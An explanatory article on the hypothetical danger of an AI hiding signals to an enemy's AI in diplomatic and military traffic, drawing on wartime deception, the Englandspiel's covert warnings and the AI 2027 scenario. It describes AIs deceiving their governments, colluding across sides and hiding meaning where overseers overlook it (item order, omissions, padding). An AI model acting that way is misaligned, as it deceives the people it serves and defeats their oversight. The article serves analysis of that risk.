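# Hidden signals to an enemy's AI in military and diplomatic traffic

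## What is a hidden signal to an enemy's AI?

Governments intercept one another's messages, and AI now helps officials draft text and helps intelligence agencies analyze what they collect. A hidden signal to an enemy's AI is a meaning that the drafting AI, without the knowledge of the officials it works for, puts in a message for the AI that reads it on the other side. No case is known, but the possibility matters because it would let an AI deal with a foreign power through its own government's official correspondence.

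Suppose a foreign ministry asks its AI to draft a routine cable, the formal written message in which ministries and embassies report to each other. The cable has five items: a visa backlog, a trade delegation's hotel, a minister's changed flight, a frigate's port visit and a request for press cuttings. The AI knows from its briefing papers that a rival government reads this embassy's traffic and leaves the first reading to an AI of its own. Every item in the draft is true, and every item belongs there. But nobody at the ministry cares in what order the five come, and the AI picks an order that it expects the rival's AI to understand as "my government is bluffing about the islands". An official skims the draft, finds nothing wrong and sends it. (Why the rival's AI should read anything at all into the order of five dull items is a real difficulty, and much of the case for or against the danger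 turns on it.)

Besides the embassy that receives the cable, four parties are involved, and each sees something different. The sending AI, which drafts, edits or schedules the message, has its instructions, its discarded drafts and whatever reason it had for listing the frigate fourth. Its owners, the officials and officers it is supposed to serve, have the finished text and perhaps a log of how the AI produced it, but neither may show the reason for the order. The receiving AI, which sorts, translates and interprets intercepted messages for the rival government, has the cable, many others like it and some sense of how this ministry usually writes, but not the sending AI's instructions. Its owners mostly see what it passes on to them, which may be a two-line summary or nothing. The two AIs could therefore exchange a signal in a cable that both governments have on file, without either government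 recognizing it.

### What the term leaves out

Encryption also hides a message's meaning, but it hides it from the enemy and with the owners' approval, and anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can tell that it is secret. A hidden signal is meant to be understood by the enemy's AI without the sender's own side knowing. A message can be encrypted and also carry a hidden signal, but the signal then reaches the enemy's AI only if the enemy breaks the cipher.

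Deception traffic is harder to distinguish from a hidden signal. It consists of false or misleading messages that a government authorises and wants its enemy to intercept, like those commanders sent on a large scale in the radio deceptions of the Second World War. A deceptive message and a hidden signal may look alike because both are written for the enemy, but the government doesn't know about the hidden signal. Deception traffic is difficult to audit partly because an AI used to write it has a legitimate reason to think hard about how the enemy will read each sentence.

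A hidden signal differs from prompt injection, which is text meant to hijack the AI that reads it. For example, an intercepted email might contain a sentence that a language model mistakes for an instruction to mark everything from this sender as harmless. Prompt injection makes the receiving AI malfunction, while a hidden signal leaves it working normally and able to understand the message, ignore it or report it. The defences differ too, because a filter that looks for smuggled commands would miss a signal hidden in the order of five true items.

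Traffic also reveals information by accident. If an embassy doubles its night-time messages, anyone listening can tell that something is happening, even though nobody meant to signal it. The definition excludes these accidental leaks, which enemies have always exploited.

### How an intercepted message reaches its reader

Signals intelligence is intelligence gained by intercepting and analysing another party's communications and other emissions. It begins with collecting signals by antenna, by tapping a cable or by copying traffic from a network. If a message is in cipher, the interceptors try to decrypt it. If they fail, they can still do traffic analysis, which means studying who sends to whom, when, how often, at what length and from where. Speech needs transcription, and foreign speech or text needs translation. A person or a machine has to pick out the few messages worth attention, often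 before anyone has translated them. Finally, an analyst writes a report for a commander or a minister, who will probably never see the original.

Each of these steps discards some information, so which signals could reach the receiving AI depends on its place in the chain. A choice between two synonyms may be lost in translation. The order of the items in a cable is kept in translation but lost in a summary. The time a message was sent is visible even if the cipher is unbroken, but a bare transcript doesn't include it. A sending AI that knew only that "an AI" reads the traffic would therefore know little about which signals could reach it.

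The front line in Ukraine offers an example of the whole chain, carried out by people. *Ukraine decodes Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’ chatter to save lives* (Kullab, 2024) describes a soldier called Mikhass, who listened to Russian radio from a basement through antennas hidden in trees. He heard the order "Brew five Chinese tea bags on 38 orange." He understood it to mean that a gun crew should prepare five Chinese-made shells and fire them at a particular Ukrainian position in a forest, and he warned the commander there with minutes to spare. A literal translation would have missed this meaning. The listeners could decode the order because they had spent months listening to the same people and had images against which to check what they heard. Outsiders can evidently learn a private code without help from the people who use it. But the Ukrainians could test their guesses against shells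 and positions, and an AI receiving a hidden remark about a government's intentions would rarely have anything so firm to check it against.

How much of this work AI does in 2026 is largely secret. The best-documented agency is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, but much of the public record even there comes from people trying to make the agency disclose more. In a freedom of information request of March 2024, the ACLU (2024), the American civil liberties group, quoted officials as saying that the NSA had used AI "for a very long time" and that intelligence agencies wanted it in every stage of their work. The group added that the agencies "may" use such tools to choose surveillance targets and to process the language of intercepted calls and texts, but it was still seeking the documents that would show whether they do. When the ACLU (2024) went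 to court the next month, its complaint listed speaker identification and "human language processing" among the NSA's uses of AI. The complaint also said that inspectors general from the NSA and the Defense Department had found basic gaps in how the agency keeps track of its AI capabilities. An agency without a complete list of the AI systems that read its intercepts would be badly placed to notice a hidden signal sent to one of them.

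Sorting is the step with the clearest evidence. In September 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA's cybersecurity chief said AI would get through tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* described NSA researchers exploring software to find the few important documents in a large pile. One expert it quoted warned that an algorithm behaves unpredictably on data unlike anything in its training. The example was facial recognition, so the warning applies only loosely to language models. Still, a cable with something odd in its composition is a little unlike the others, and the sending AI could not be sure whether the rival's sorter would select it, misfile it or drop it.

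Enthusiasm for AI has met the most open criticism in translation. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026), Michal Rahimi explained that armies are tempted to use it because they lack linguists. In 2016 fewer than 500 people in the three British services together had a professional working command of a foreign language. American guidelines call for at least 80 percent of special operations forces to have some minimum proficiency, and in 2023 only three of the eight active-duty Army formations met the target. Rahimi thinks AI will not make up for the shortage, which she blames on decades in which governments treated military linguists as an afterthought. The shortage matters for hidden signals however good machine translation is. An army that uses it because it has no linguists also has nobody to compare the translation with the original,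 where a signal in the wording would be.

Errors of emphasis can also arise in reporting. Kelsey Atherton, interviewed in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), said AI may lead defence attachés and diplomats to believe they have more information, and more accurate information, than they do, partly because of its authoritative tone. Atherton also expected official tools to repeat known faults of civilian ones, such as giving a fact less weight because of where it appears in a document. If that is right, the order of items in a cable can already change what an AI system reports, even when neither side intends it. This would make a deliberate signal harder to distinguish from an accidental effect.

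### Who drafts the messages

The US State Department is unusually open about using AI for writing. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helped pay for the department's AI, reports in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* that staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, or about 2.3 million in the year. The department's chat tool, StateChat, has reached 62,000 employees, and the fund credits it with shortening tasks that used to take hours of manual research and drafting. An earlier news report, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025), said people used it to transcribe notes, draft emails and analyse diplomatic cables. ExecutiveGov mentions that the department's other AI systems include a separate toolset for correspondence.

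None of this shows that an AI has written a secret cable or sent one by itself. StateChat is approved for sensitive but unclassified information. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) is enthusiastic about AI in diplomacy but concedes that the tools it describes, many of them built by staff for their own offices, "are not for high-stakes use". There is less public evidence about armed forces. The same article reports similar gains at the Defense Department from fitting existing tools into people's daily work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that AI models have quietly taken on routine jobs in the US military, listing "communications" alongside coding and IT tickets. That could mean anything from tidying an email to wording an order.

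The hypothetical cable is a modest step beyond current practice. It would require an AI that drafts routine traffic and an official who reads the draft quickly, and both plausibly exist. It would also require the AI to have something it wants to tell a foreign power, and there is no evidence of that in any ministry.

Diplomatic prose would suit such an AI rather well, since its readers already look for very small differences. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* describes drafting agents that can distinguish "took note of", which is neutral, from "welcomed", which implies endorsement, and "condemned", the strongest rebuke. Any competent official would catch a "welcomed" that should have been a "condemned", so the openings for a hidden signal are in smaller choices, where the official would accept either option.

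### Which messages the enemy can be expected to read

A sending AI can signal to a rival only in traffic that the rival reads, and it would seldom be told which traffic that is. Some traffic is open, such as press statements, plain-language radio and the tea-bag orders in the Ukrainian forest. Some is weakly protected because the equipment is old, the users are careless, or the cipher has a flaw that the enemy has found. Governments also expose some traffic on purpose, to deceive a rival or to warn it without a formal note. Deliberately exposed traffic is the most reliable choice for the sending AI, because the AI's owners have made sure that the enemy is listening.

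For now, strong encryption hides the words of a message but not the pattern of sending. On 2 December 2026, in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA told those who run the most sensitive American government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A cable that nobody abroad can read this year may therefore be readable in five years. By then, a hidden remark about next week's exercise would be worthless, but one about what the AI itself wants might still be useful.

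Part of the NSA's urgency came from AI companies. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company made its discovery independently of the other. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the American standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the results. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, went further and publicly told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used families of encryption,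 is affected.

The announcement names no diplomatic or military cipher, and it does not show that governments can now read each other's cables. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, which intercepts foreign traffic itself, but they have published no method that another state could copy. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Owners who let an AI write freely on an encrypted line, assuming no enemy will ever see the text, have less reason for confidence than they had in November.

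### Where the worry comes from

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, gave concrete form to the fear that rival governments' AIs might make a deal without their owners' knowledge. It tells a year-by-year story of an AI race between two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings and said that much of the story was guesswork. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's system Agent-5 has by 2028 become the trusted adviser of most senior American officials while secretly pursuing its own goals. Only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands this, because it recognises what it would do in the same position. The two AIs have different aims, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

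Under the pact, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Each country soon gives its AI more power to keep up. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace deal built around the AIs' proposal for a jointly designed successor that will replace both AIs. The deal is a compromise between the two AIs, though the humans believe it is one between America and China. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone.

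The story does not explain how Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, two AIs on opposite sides of a military rivalry, opened a conversation that neither government noticed. It covers their agreement in half a sentence and refers the reader to an appendix on coordination technology, which explains why a deal would hold. Each side watches the other install the successor, and a side that cheats when the job is, say, 30 percent done must fight the 30 percent of its own machines that already obey the treaty. This mechanism enforces a bargain after the parties have struck it, with both governments looking on.

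Two other passages come closer. In a footnote, copies of Agent-5 sealed in secure facilities leak secrets to the rest of the collective through loopholes. But Agent-5 built those loopholes itself, and the copies are one system with one set of aims. In the more hopeful "slowdown" ending, researchers cut the links between copies of an earlier model, Agent-4, and question them separately. The copies all arrive at the same simple excuse, that their work is too complicated for humans to follow, but contradict one another when asked for details. This is fiction and proves nothing, but it shows that Kokotajlo and colleagues found it believable that even identical AIs, once separated, could manage little more than a crude shared excuse. DeepCent-2 is not a copy of Agent-5, so the two would find it harder still to coordinate.

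Critics have mostly questioned the bargain between the AIs, not the channel they would use to negotiate it. *AI 2027 Response* expresses doubt that anyone could extract an AI's values and transplant them into a successor. It suggests that the two systems might prefer to fight, or to agree on a kind of Russian roulette in which chance decides which of them is eliminated. That agreement would also have to be negotiated, so the systems would still need a channel.

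The scenario does give Agent-5 a possible opportunity to do so, since it lists intelligence analysis, command and control, and counterespionage among the system's military uses. If DeepCent-2 held the matching posts in Beijing, each AI would routinely read intercepted traffic that the other had helped to write. The AIs might find easier routes, such as a hacked server or an obscure page on the open internet. But those would require an AI to make a connection that its owners had forbidden, whereas both governments intercept each other's traffic on purpose.

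## How have commanders written messages for enemy interceptors?

In the Second World War, some commanders sent radio messages for the enemy to intercept. Their superiors approved these messages, so they were deception traffic and not hidden signals. But the people who wrote them had the same problem that a sending AI would have. They had to put something into ordinary-looking traffic that a stranger on the other side would notice, pass on and understand as intended. Two well-recorded examples are a single false message from Midway in May 1942 and the months of false traffic around the Normandy landings of June 1944.

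### The water shortage at Midway

In the spring of 1942 American codebreakers, who could read part of the Japanese navy's main code, found references to a coming attack on a place the Japanese called "AF". Analysts in the Philippines had identified AF in March as Midway, an American base in the middle of the Pacific. Hypo, the Navy codebreaking station in Hawaii led by Joseph Rochefort, agreed because the Japanese used designators beginning with A for American places. Frederick Parker recounts in NSA's *A Priceless Advantage* that in Washington the Navy's own analysts thought AF was a communications designator, not a place, while others guessed Samoa, Hawaii or the West Coast of the United States.

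Jasper Holmes, one of Rochefort's staff, came up with the idea for a test. Parker, in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, published the recollection of Donald Showers, a young officer who sat next to Holmes. One day in mid-May, Rochefort came over with a colleague, Tommy Dyer, and asked how they might confirm that AF was Midway. Holmes had learned about the island's water supply while at the University of Hawaii, and he knew that an undersea cable from Oahu to Midway still worked. He proposed using the cable to tell the island's commander to report by radio, in plain language, that the freshwater plant had broken down. Joe Finnegan, another analyst, predicted that the Japanese on Wake Island would almost certainly hear the report and, if AF was Midway, would promptly tell Tokyo. Rochefort told Holmes the idea was "very good."

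Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet and had to approve every deception, approved this one. The order went to Midway by cable on 18 or 19 May, and Midway radioed its complaint to the naval district headquarters in Hawaii. (Station HYPO's *Path to Midway* (2016) dates the broadcast to 20 May; the International Date Line may explain some of the disagreement.) On 22 May the Allied codebreaking centre in Melbourne issued its translation of a Japanese intelligence report that the "AF air unit" had told the naval district it had "only enough water for two weeks".

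Melbourne's analysts added a note that they had asked Hawaii to check the complaint, because if it was authentic it would confirm that AF was Midway. Evidently nobody had told them about the trick. It made no difference whether Midway was short of water, as long as only Midway had reported a shortage.

The test worked because the Americans could read the messages the Japanese sent one another about it. They had a label for a place they could not identify, and they needed the Japanese to use it alongside a detail that pointed to only one place. The listeners on Wake only had to think the false report worth passing on, and Holmes had assumed that anyone planning to occupy a small island would care about its drinking water. The report did not have to fool anyone for long or change what the Japanese fleet did. The cable also mattered because it kept the instruction to Midway off the radio, where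 the Japanese might have intercepted it.

Luck also played a part. On 26 May Nimitz wrote that his codebreakers were copying about 60 percent of the Japanese messages they could have copied and decoding about 40 percent of those, so they were reading roughly a quarter of the traffic (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). If the report about AF was a typical message, they had only about a one in four chance of reading it. The report settled the question, but if they had not seen it, the question would have stayed open, because the Japanese might have reported the shortage in one of the many messages the Americans missed.

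It is less clear who needed convincing. According to a short NSA account of the episode, Nimitz could not commit his limited forces on a hunch. Yet by 18 May he had already hurried his carriers back towards Pearl Harbor and sent submarines north-west of Midway, where decrypts suggested the Japanese would launch their aircraft, so he seems to have largely made up his mind. The water message had more effect on the argument with Washington, which, according to Parker, it ended.

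The Americans left few written records of the episode. Parker searched the fleet commander's message files and war diary for May 1942 and found neither the order to Midway nor the decision to send it, so he wrote in his official history that there was "no direct evidence" for the story. Showers, who had been in the room, then wrote to correct him. The files contained the enemy's reaction to the deception, but anyone using them to audit Midway's radio log would have found a false statement about water and no sign of who had approved it.

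### Imitating an army group

In Operation Fortitude, the deception that covered the Normandy landings, the Allies tried to keep the German army's strength near the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France closest to England, both before the landings and for weeks afterwards. They did this partly by inventing a threat to the area, the First United States Army Group (FUSAG), supposedly a force of about a million men gathering in south-east England. FUSAG had a real and famous commander, General George Patton, and some real soldiers, but much of it consisted of empty tents, dummy landing craft and radio traffic.

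The false traffic had to come from the right places because the Germans could locate a transmitter by taking bearings on it. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, cites a British estimate that the Germans could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours. The planners therefore gave their imaginary divisions real radio units. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Quicksilver II* (2025), the American 3103rd Signal Service Battalion had 17 radio teams at 13 sites in south-east England and could imitate any American unit of divisional size or larger. It sent an average of 230 false messages a day. Canadian signallers near Dover also sent dummy traffic, some of it relayed by a station in the tunnels under Dover Castle that English Heritage has reconstructed.

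Men of a British unit, 5 Wireless Group, watched troops rehearse a landing from the sea, wrote a script based on what they had heard, recorded themselves performing it, and then broadcast the recording. One specially equipped truck could send six signals at once and so sound like a division. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, this small group could mimic a corps of 45,000 men. Ricklefs, in *Fortitude South*, explains that the signallers copied so closely because many of them had no training in producing the kind of messages the Germans were used to hearing. They recorded real exercises on magnetic wire and then wrote scripts to send at set times.

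Further north, the Allies used the same methods to suggest an invasion of Norway. Donovan (2002), in *Strategic Deception*, describes how Colonel R. M. MacLeod created a "Fourth Army" of more than 250,000 men in Scotland, most of them fictitious. Its radio network began sending on 22 March 1944 and was complete by 6 April. Three days after the network started, a German fighter strafed Edinburgh Castle, the Fourth Army's headquarters, though Donovan acknowledges that this may have been a coincidence.

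Many of the signallers' messages were dull. Besides readiness reports and unit movements, Donovan lists supply problems, emergency leave and individual soldiers' pay, all in a code that the Germans could easily break. Military police networks reported drunken soldiers in coastal towns and large convoys on the roads at night. To make sure that the enemy heard these messages, the Allies chose which German listening stations to bomb and which to leave working.

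A German account suggests that making the messages dull was a sound choice. In *German Radio Intelligence*, written after the war, General Albert Praun, who became head of signals for the German army and armed forces in 1944, described what his listeners had found useful. He recalled that they foresaw an attack near Naples because a small supply unit mentioned an issue of rum, which the British gave their troops before an assault. They also traced an American airborne division from Italy to England through a message about a soldier facing a paternity suit at home, because his shipment number matched the missing division's code designation. Listeners who relied on such details might well have been suspicious of an army group whose messages never mentioned routine matters such as problems with pay.

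Call signs mattered for the same reason. In 1942 British stations still used call signs from recognisable families, such as FBA, FBAE and FBB, which made it easy for German analysts to pick out a network. A false network had to keep the habits of a real one. The British learned how much those habits revealed when they captured a German intercept company's files at El Alamein that year, and they then began changing call signs and frequencies at irregular intervals. Praun does not connect the capture with Fortitude, but the files gave the British an unusually direct view of how the Germans analysed their traffic.

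Mistakes were harder to get right, because scripted traffic had to be about as careless as the real army's was at the time to be believed. The history blog Weapons and Warfare, not a strong source, reports that the scriptwriters left their traffic unpolished and included requests for repeats. Perfect traffic would have looked suspicious, but careless traffic could too. In 1940 and 1941, real British operators named their units so freely that the Germans at first took it for deliberate deception. Praun's colleagues accepted the names only when the contents of other messages confirmed them.

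Commanders also had to plan radio silences, because an army about to attack usually stops transmitting. On 14 May 1944 SHAEF, General Eisenhower's headquarters, ordered FUSAG to keep radio silence for a period that did not include the real invasion. The Eisenhower Foundation (2025), which reproduces the order, suggests that this would help accustom the Germans to silences that were not followed by an attack. Praun's account makes this believable. Before the invasion of Sicily his analysts picked up a British message about a successful landing, which turned out to be an exercise off the African coast. The mistake made them so cautious that one of them delayed reporting the real landing on the Italian mainland, thinking that it was another exercise. FUSAG had to sound like an army group still waiting to invade, so after the Normandy landings SHAEF allowed it and the 3103rd to break the genuine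 radio silence ordered on 5 June (Eisenhower Foundation, 2025).

### Who approved the traffic

Colonel John Bevan ran the London Controlling Section, a small body that Churchill set up in 1941 and that had overall control of Allied deception. Donovan writes that the section approved and coordinated the deceptions of all the Allied agencies, while a SHAEF staff called Ops B planned the part concerning the invasion. SHAEF also rationed the units and equipment used for deception. In a draft of 14 February 1944, which the Eisenhower Foundation (2025) reproduces, it allotted the Supreme Commander three sections of 5 Wireless Group and 100 inflatable dummies.

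These staffs approved a story, but probably not every sentence. Signal units turned the exercises into scripts, and at 230 messages a day the 3103rd alone would have sent about 6,900 a month. Senior officers could check that the traffic as a whole put the right corps in the right county, but they could hardly have read every query about leave. Many of the people further down did not know that they were part of a deception. A signaller who wanted to send the Germans a hidden message of his own would have had plenty of places to put it, though nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone did. An AI doing the same job would have at least as many, and the easiest to use would be the details that the approved story did not specify.

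### What the decrypts showed

The Allies could follow the effect of their deception because German intelligence officers radioed their assessments to Berlin and to commanders in the field, enciphered on the Enigma machine. The British could often read these messages as quickly as their intended recipients. Tavares calls this a closed loop. The planners put out a story, saw from the decrypts whether the Germans believed it, and then developed it or quietly disowned it. His examples mostly concern agents' reports, but the decrypts also revealed what the Germans believed about the Allied forces, which was partly based on Allied radio traffic.

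The Germans badly overestimated the Allied forces in England. In January 1944 they thought there were 55 divisions there, when there were 37. By May their estimate was 79, when there were 52. On 30 May Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that the Allies had more than ninety. He expected feints, perhaps in Normandy, and a main attack at the Pas-de-Calais. The Americans learned of the conversation because they were also reading Japanese messages. On 8 July, a month after the landings, Hitler was still warning his commanders of a probable second landing in the sector of the Fifteenth Army, which guarded the Pas-de-Calais. That army could not begin even a partial move to Normandy until 28 July, according to Ricklefs.

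The decrypts were better evidence of what the Germans believed than of why they believed it. The January estimate was already about 50% too high, and the May estimate was too high by almost exactly the same proportion. But the Fourth Army's radio network did not start transmitting until late March, so the spring's false traffic cannot have started the error, though it may have sustained it as the real armies grew. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Quicksilver I* (2025) mentions a decrypt of 10 January which showed that the Germans had already discovered an American army group in England. The planners could then build on something the Germans believed they had found for themselves.

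Hitler had also concluded that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais before most of the traffic began. In a directive of 3 November 1943, quoted by the Eisenhower Foundation (2025), he wrote that the enemy "must and will attack" near the sites from which he meant to bombard England with long-range weapons. The false traffic only had to avoid contradicting him. German office politics may have helped too. The CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* relates that Colonel von Roenne, who estimated the size of the invasion forces, learned that the SS intelligence service was halving his figures. That gave him a reason to inflate them. An Allied officer who read an inflated total in a decrypt could not have told how much of the excess came from the false traffic and how much from this rivalry.

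### How much the radio traffic achieved

Historians disagree about whether the radio deception did much. One argument that it did is that Allied fighters kept most German reconnaissance aircraft away from England, which left German intelligence heavily dependent on intercepts and agents. But according to a British post-war assessment that Tavares quotes, the Germans got their picture of the invasion armies almost entirely from two double agents and their associates. Tavares also points out that the German army's mobile listening units in Norway had moved to Finland to work against the Russians. Some of the intended listeners for the Fourth Army's signals may therefore have been gone, although Praun mentions a fixed station at Bergen that had covered Britain since 1942.

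Praun's account is hard to interpret. He says radio intelligence had identified about 95 percent of the units that landed in Normandy before they left Britain, and he adds, "No radio deceptions were recognized." That would be true if a deception had fooled his men, but also if they had never heard it. The 95 percent figure doesn't settle which happened, because they could have identified nearly all the real divisions and still believed in many false ones.

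After the landings, the officer in charge of the German listening service in the west compared the divisions already in Normandy with those his service had identified in Britain, and concluded that too few remained for a second landing. If he had believed FUSAG was anywhere near its advertised strength, he should have found a large force left over. If Praun remembered this correctly, the radio deception failed to fool the listening service, and the fear of a second landing survived higher up, where General Jodl and Hitler often distrusted radio intelligence. Praun adds that the Western Intelligence Branch agreed with the listeners, but that branch seems to have been von Roenne's own office, which the CIA review describes as one of the deception's main victims.

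The two accounts can't both be right about that office, and Praun had reason to defend his service. He wrote after the defeat, and in his history the listeners are generally right and Hitler generally ignores them. Still, the doubts about the radio traffic are serious enough that Fortitude's success should not count as proof that intercepts alone can mislead an enemy. The traffic probably helped by agreeing with everything else. Roger Hesketh, one of the officers who ran the deception, was struck by how thin the evidence that misled the Germans was. In a passage that Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes, he suggested that people too readily accept scraps of information from a place they cannot see into.

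### What the writers had to know

Both operations depended on knowing the enemy's interceptors. Finnegan could name the island where the Japanese would pick up the message, and the British had seen German intercept files. Both also needed a text that the interceptors would think worth reporting and have no special reason to doubt. A reader who was suspicious enough could reject even a genuine text. Before the Battle of Midway, Robert Theobald, the American admiral sent to defend Alaska, received accurate intelligence from decrypts about the Japanese force approaching him. He took it for a Japanese trick and stationed his main force 400 miles south of his base.

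A commander who can see how the enemy responds to a deception can tell whether it worked and is worth repeating. On 24 May 1942 General MacArthur proposed another radio deception, and Nimitz approved it. A seaplane tender and a cruiser steamed around the Coral Sea exchanging the kind of traffic that aircraft carriers produce. Japanese analysts told their commander, Admiral Yamamoto, who was on his way to Midway, that an American carrier force was still in the Coral Sea. According to the NSA history, Nimitz probably never found out that the deception had worked. In North Africa, Field Marshal Rommel was able to follow the enemy's response. He had a few radio stations imitate large forces deep in the desert, and his own listeners heard the British send tanks to meet them, on one occasion an armoured division.

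An AI that drafts embassy cables would normally be in Nimitz's position, or a worse one, because it would not know who reads the cables and would see no decrypts. A government that used an AI for deception traffic would have to give it much more: what is known about the enemy's reader, examples of traffic the reader believed, and reports of how the enemy reacted. The AI could use all of this for a message of its own. Its task would still be harder than that of Rochefort's staff, who only had to find two letters beside a remark about water. The AI would have to recognise a sign in the intercepted traffic that the receiving AI had understood, and its owners would have the same intercepts.

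## What happened when a captured operator hid a warning in supervised traffic?

In 1942 German officers in the occupied Netherlands began sending deceptive messages to London over captured radios, and a captured operator, Huub Lauwers, added a warning. The affair became known as the Englandspiel, or "England game". Lauwers was a Dutchman trained by the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain had set up in 1940 to organise sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. The Germans wrote his messages and watched him send them. Like a sending AI, he sent text that other people had approved to a reader on the other side of the war.

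### A mistake that should have been there

Lauwers parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941 with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis. Lauwers's transmitter had a faulty switch, so he did not make radio contact with London until 3 January 1942. On 6 March the Germans arrested him in The Hague while he was carrying three coded messages. Hermann Giskes, who ran counter-espionage in the Netherlands for German military intelligence (the Abwehr), asked him to keep transmitting under German control.

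Lauwers's SOE instructors had told him that a captured agent could, after a while, work for the enemy, provided that he left out his security check, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. Lauwers gave up his code within hours, once he saw how much the Germans had learned about British codes from earlier arrests. He agreed to transmit after Giskes promised to spare Taconis a trial and execution.

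A security check is a quirk that an agent and headquarters agree on in advance. Lauwers's was a spelling mistake at the sixteenth letter of a message or at a multiple of sixteen. He made the mistake while he was free and was to leave it out if captured. The Germans would see nothing odd in a correctly spelled word, but London would know the mistake was missing. An omission can carry a message whenever the reader expects the missing thing and knows what its absence means. It suits a prisoner well because captors who forbid him to add anything still can't make him include something they have never heard of.

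The Germans had heard of security checks, though, so Lauwers had to give them one. He told them his was to send "stip" or "step" instead of "stop". The British Foreign Office explained SOE's general method for this to Dutch investigators in 1949. According to *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024), each agent had a "bluff" check, which he could reveal under interrogation, and a "true" check, which he was never to reveal. After his arrest, his messages would contain the bluff check but not the true one.

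Lauwers's check was weak because it could depend on a single letter, and many agents' messages reached London garbled. Suppose interference corrupted one letter in ten (an invented figure) and London looked only at the sixteenth letter. A message that Lauwers had spelled correctly would have a one in ten chance of arriving with a mistake there and looking genuine. The chance of five such messages in a row all looking genuine would be one in 100,000. London could have removed most of the doubt by comparing messages over a few weeks, but according to TracesOfWar, it judged each missing check separately.

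### CAU and GHT

In mid-March Lauwers sent three messages that he had coded before his arrest, which still contained his check. On 19 March he sent his first message for the Germans and left the check out. All 17 messages he had sent as a free man had contained the correct check. MI6, the British intelligence service, which was then receiving SOE's traffic, noticed the change and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or interference. He postponed an agent's arrival but let a supply drop go ahead.

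Lauwers thought his warning had worked. London might well delay an agent if it knew he was a prisoner and wanted to deceive the Germans in return, and the supplies it dropped were poor and did not include a transmitter. Then, on the night of 27 March, an agent called Nol Baatsen landed and the Germans arrested him. Lauwers refused to continue until Giskes promised again that the Germans would not execute the captured agents. Even then he still suspected that London was deceiving the Germans, but he could not tell from its responses whether he was right.

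Lauwers also tried more direct warnings. Operators used a three-letter code to announce a change of frequency, and the code QRU to say that they had no more messages. Lauwers later said that he had replaced the frequency code with GHT and QRU with CAU, the two halves of "caught". He also sent the whole word a few times, followed by the signal for a mistake, to make it look like a slip. In August he hid the words "worked with Jerry", Jerry being British slang for the Germans, in the meaningless letters that opened and closed each message.

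A German operator watched Lauwers while he did this. Giskes had drafted the messages, so Lauwers could change little of the text and could hide a warning only in spelling mistakes, procedure codes and padding. The Germans eventually suspected that he was altering messages, and he had to abandon the second part of his August warning. In October they moved him to a prison at Haaren, and a German operator took over his radio.

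London did not react to the extra letters. According to TracesOfWar's summary, the historian Loe de Jong thought nobody there was in a position to notice them. Young operators wrote down the groups of letters, and other people decoded them, probably ignoring the padding and the frequency codes. CAU and GHT were far apart, and a clerk who saw the error signal might cross out the group before it. The transcripts that went to SOE's country sections left out the padding. Lauwers had put the letters where the Germans would see only routine or error, which also hid them from the British.

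Nobody can now check Lauwers's story against the messages, because the British burned SOE's telegrams after the war. The main evidence for CAU, GHT and "worked with Jerry" is his own word, including the epilogue he wrote for Giskes's memoir. The Spectator's review *Counter-Espionage* (1953) accepted that he had taken "infinite and ingenious pains" to warn London. There is better evidence for the missing security checks, because Richard Dobson, who headed the Dutch section from early 1944, confirmed in August 1945 that telegrams had arrived without them.

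### Missing checks from other prisoners

Han Jordaan, another SOE operator, gave up his code after his arrest in May 1942 but withheld his security check. A German operator sent the first message without it. London replied by ordering Jordaan to teach a local recruit to use a security check and reminding him not to forget his own. The Germans now knew he had withheld something, and he more or less had to give them the check. In 1949 the British ambassador in The Hague reported a similar accusation about the first captured agent, whom London had supposedly rebuked for using his codes wrongly.

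Gerard van Hemert, who landed in July 1942, never revealed his security check. A German operator used his radio, and somebody in London wrote on the telegrams that the check was missing, but London kept in contact anyway.

MI6 took a missing check as a reason to stop, whereas SOE looked for an innocent explanation. When MI6's agent Willem van der Reyden left his check out of a message he sent for the Germans, MI6 broke off contact. It did the same in October 1942, after the Germans used the radio of another of its agents, Peter Niermeyer, and the first message had no check. The same German services had captured SOE's agents, and SOE had the same kind of omission to rely on.

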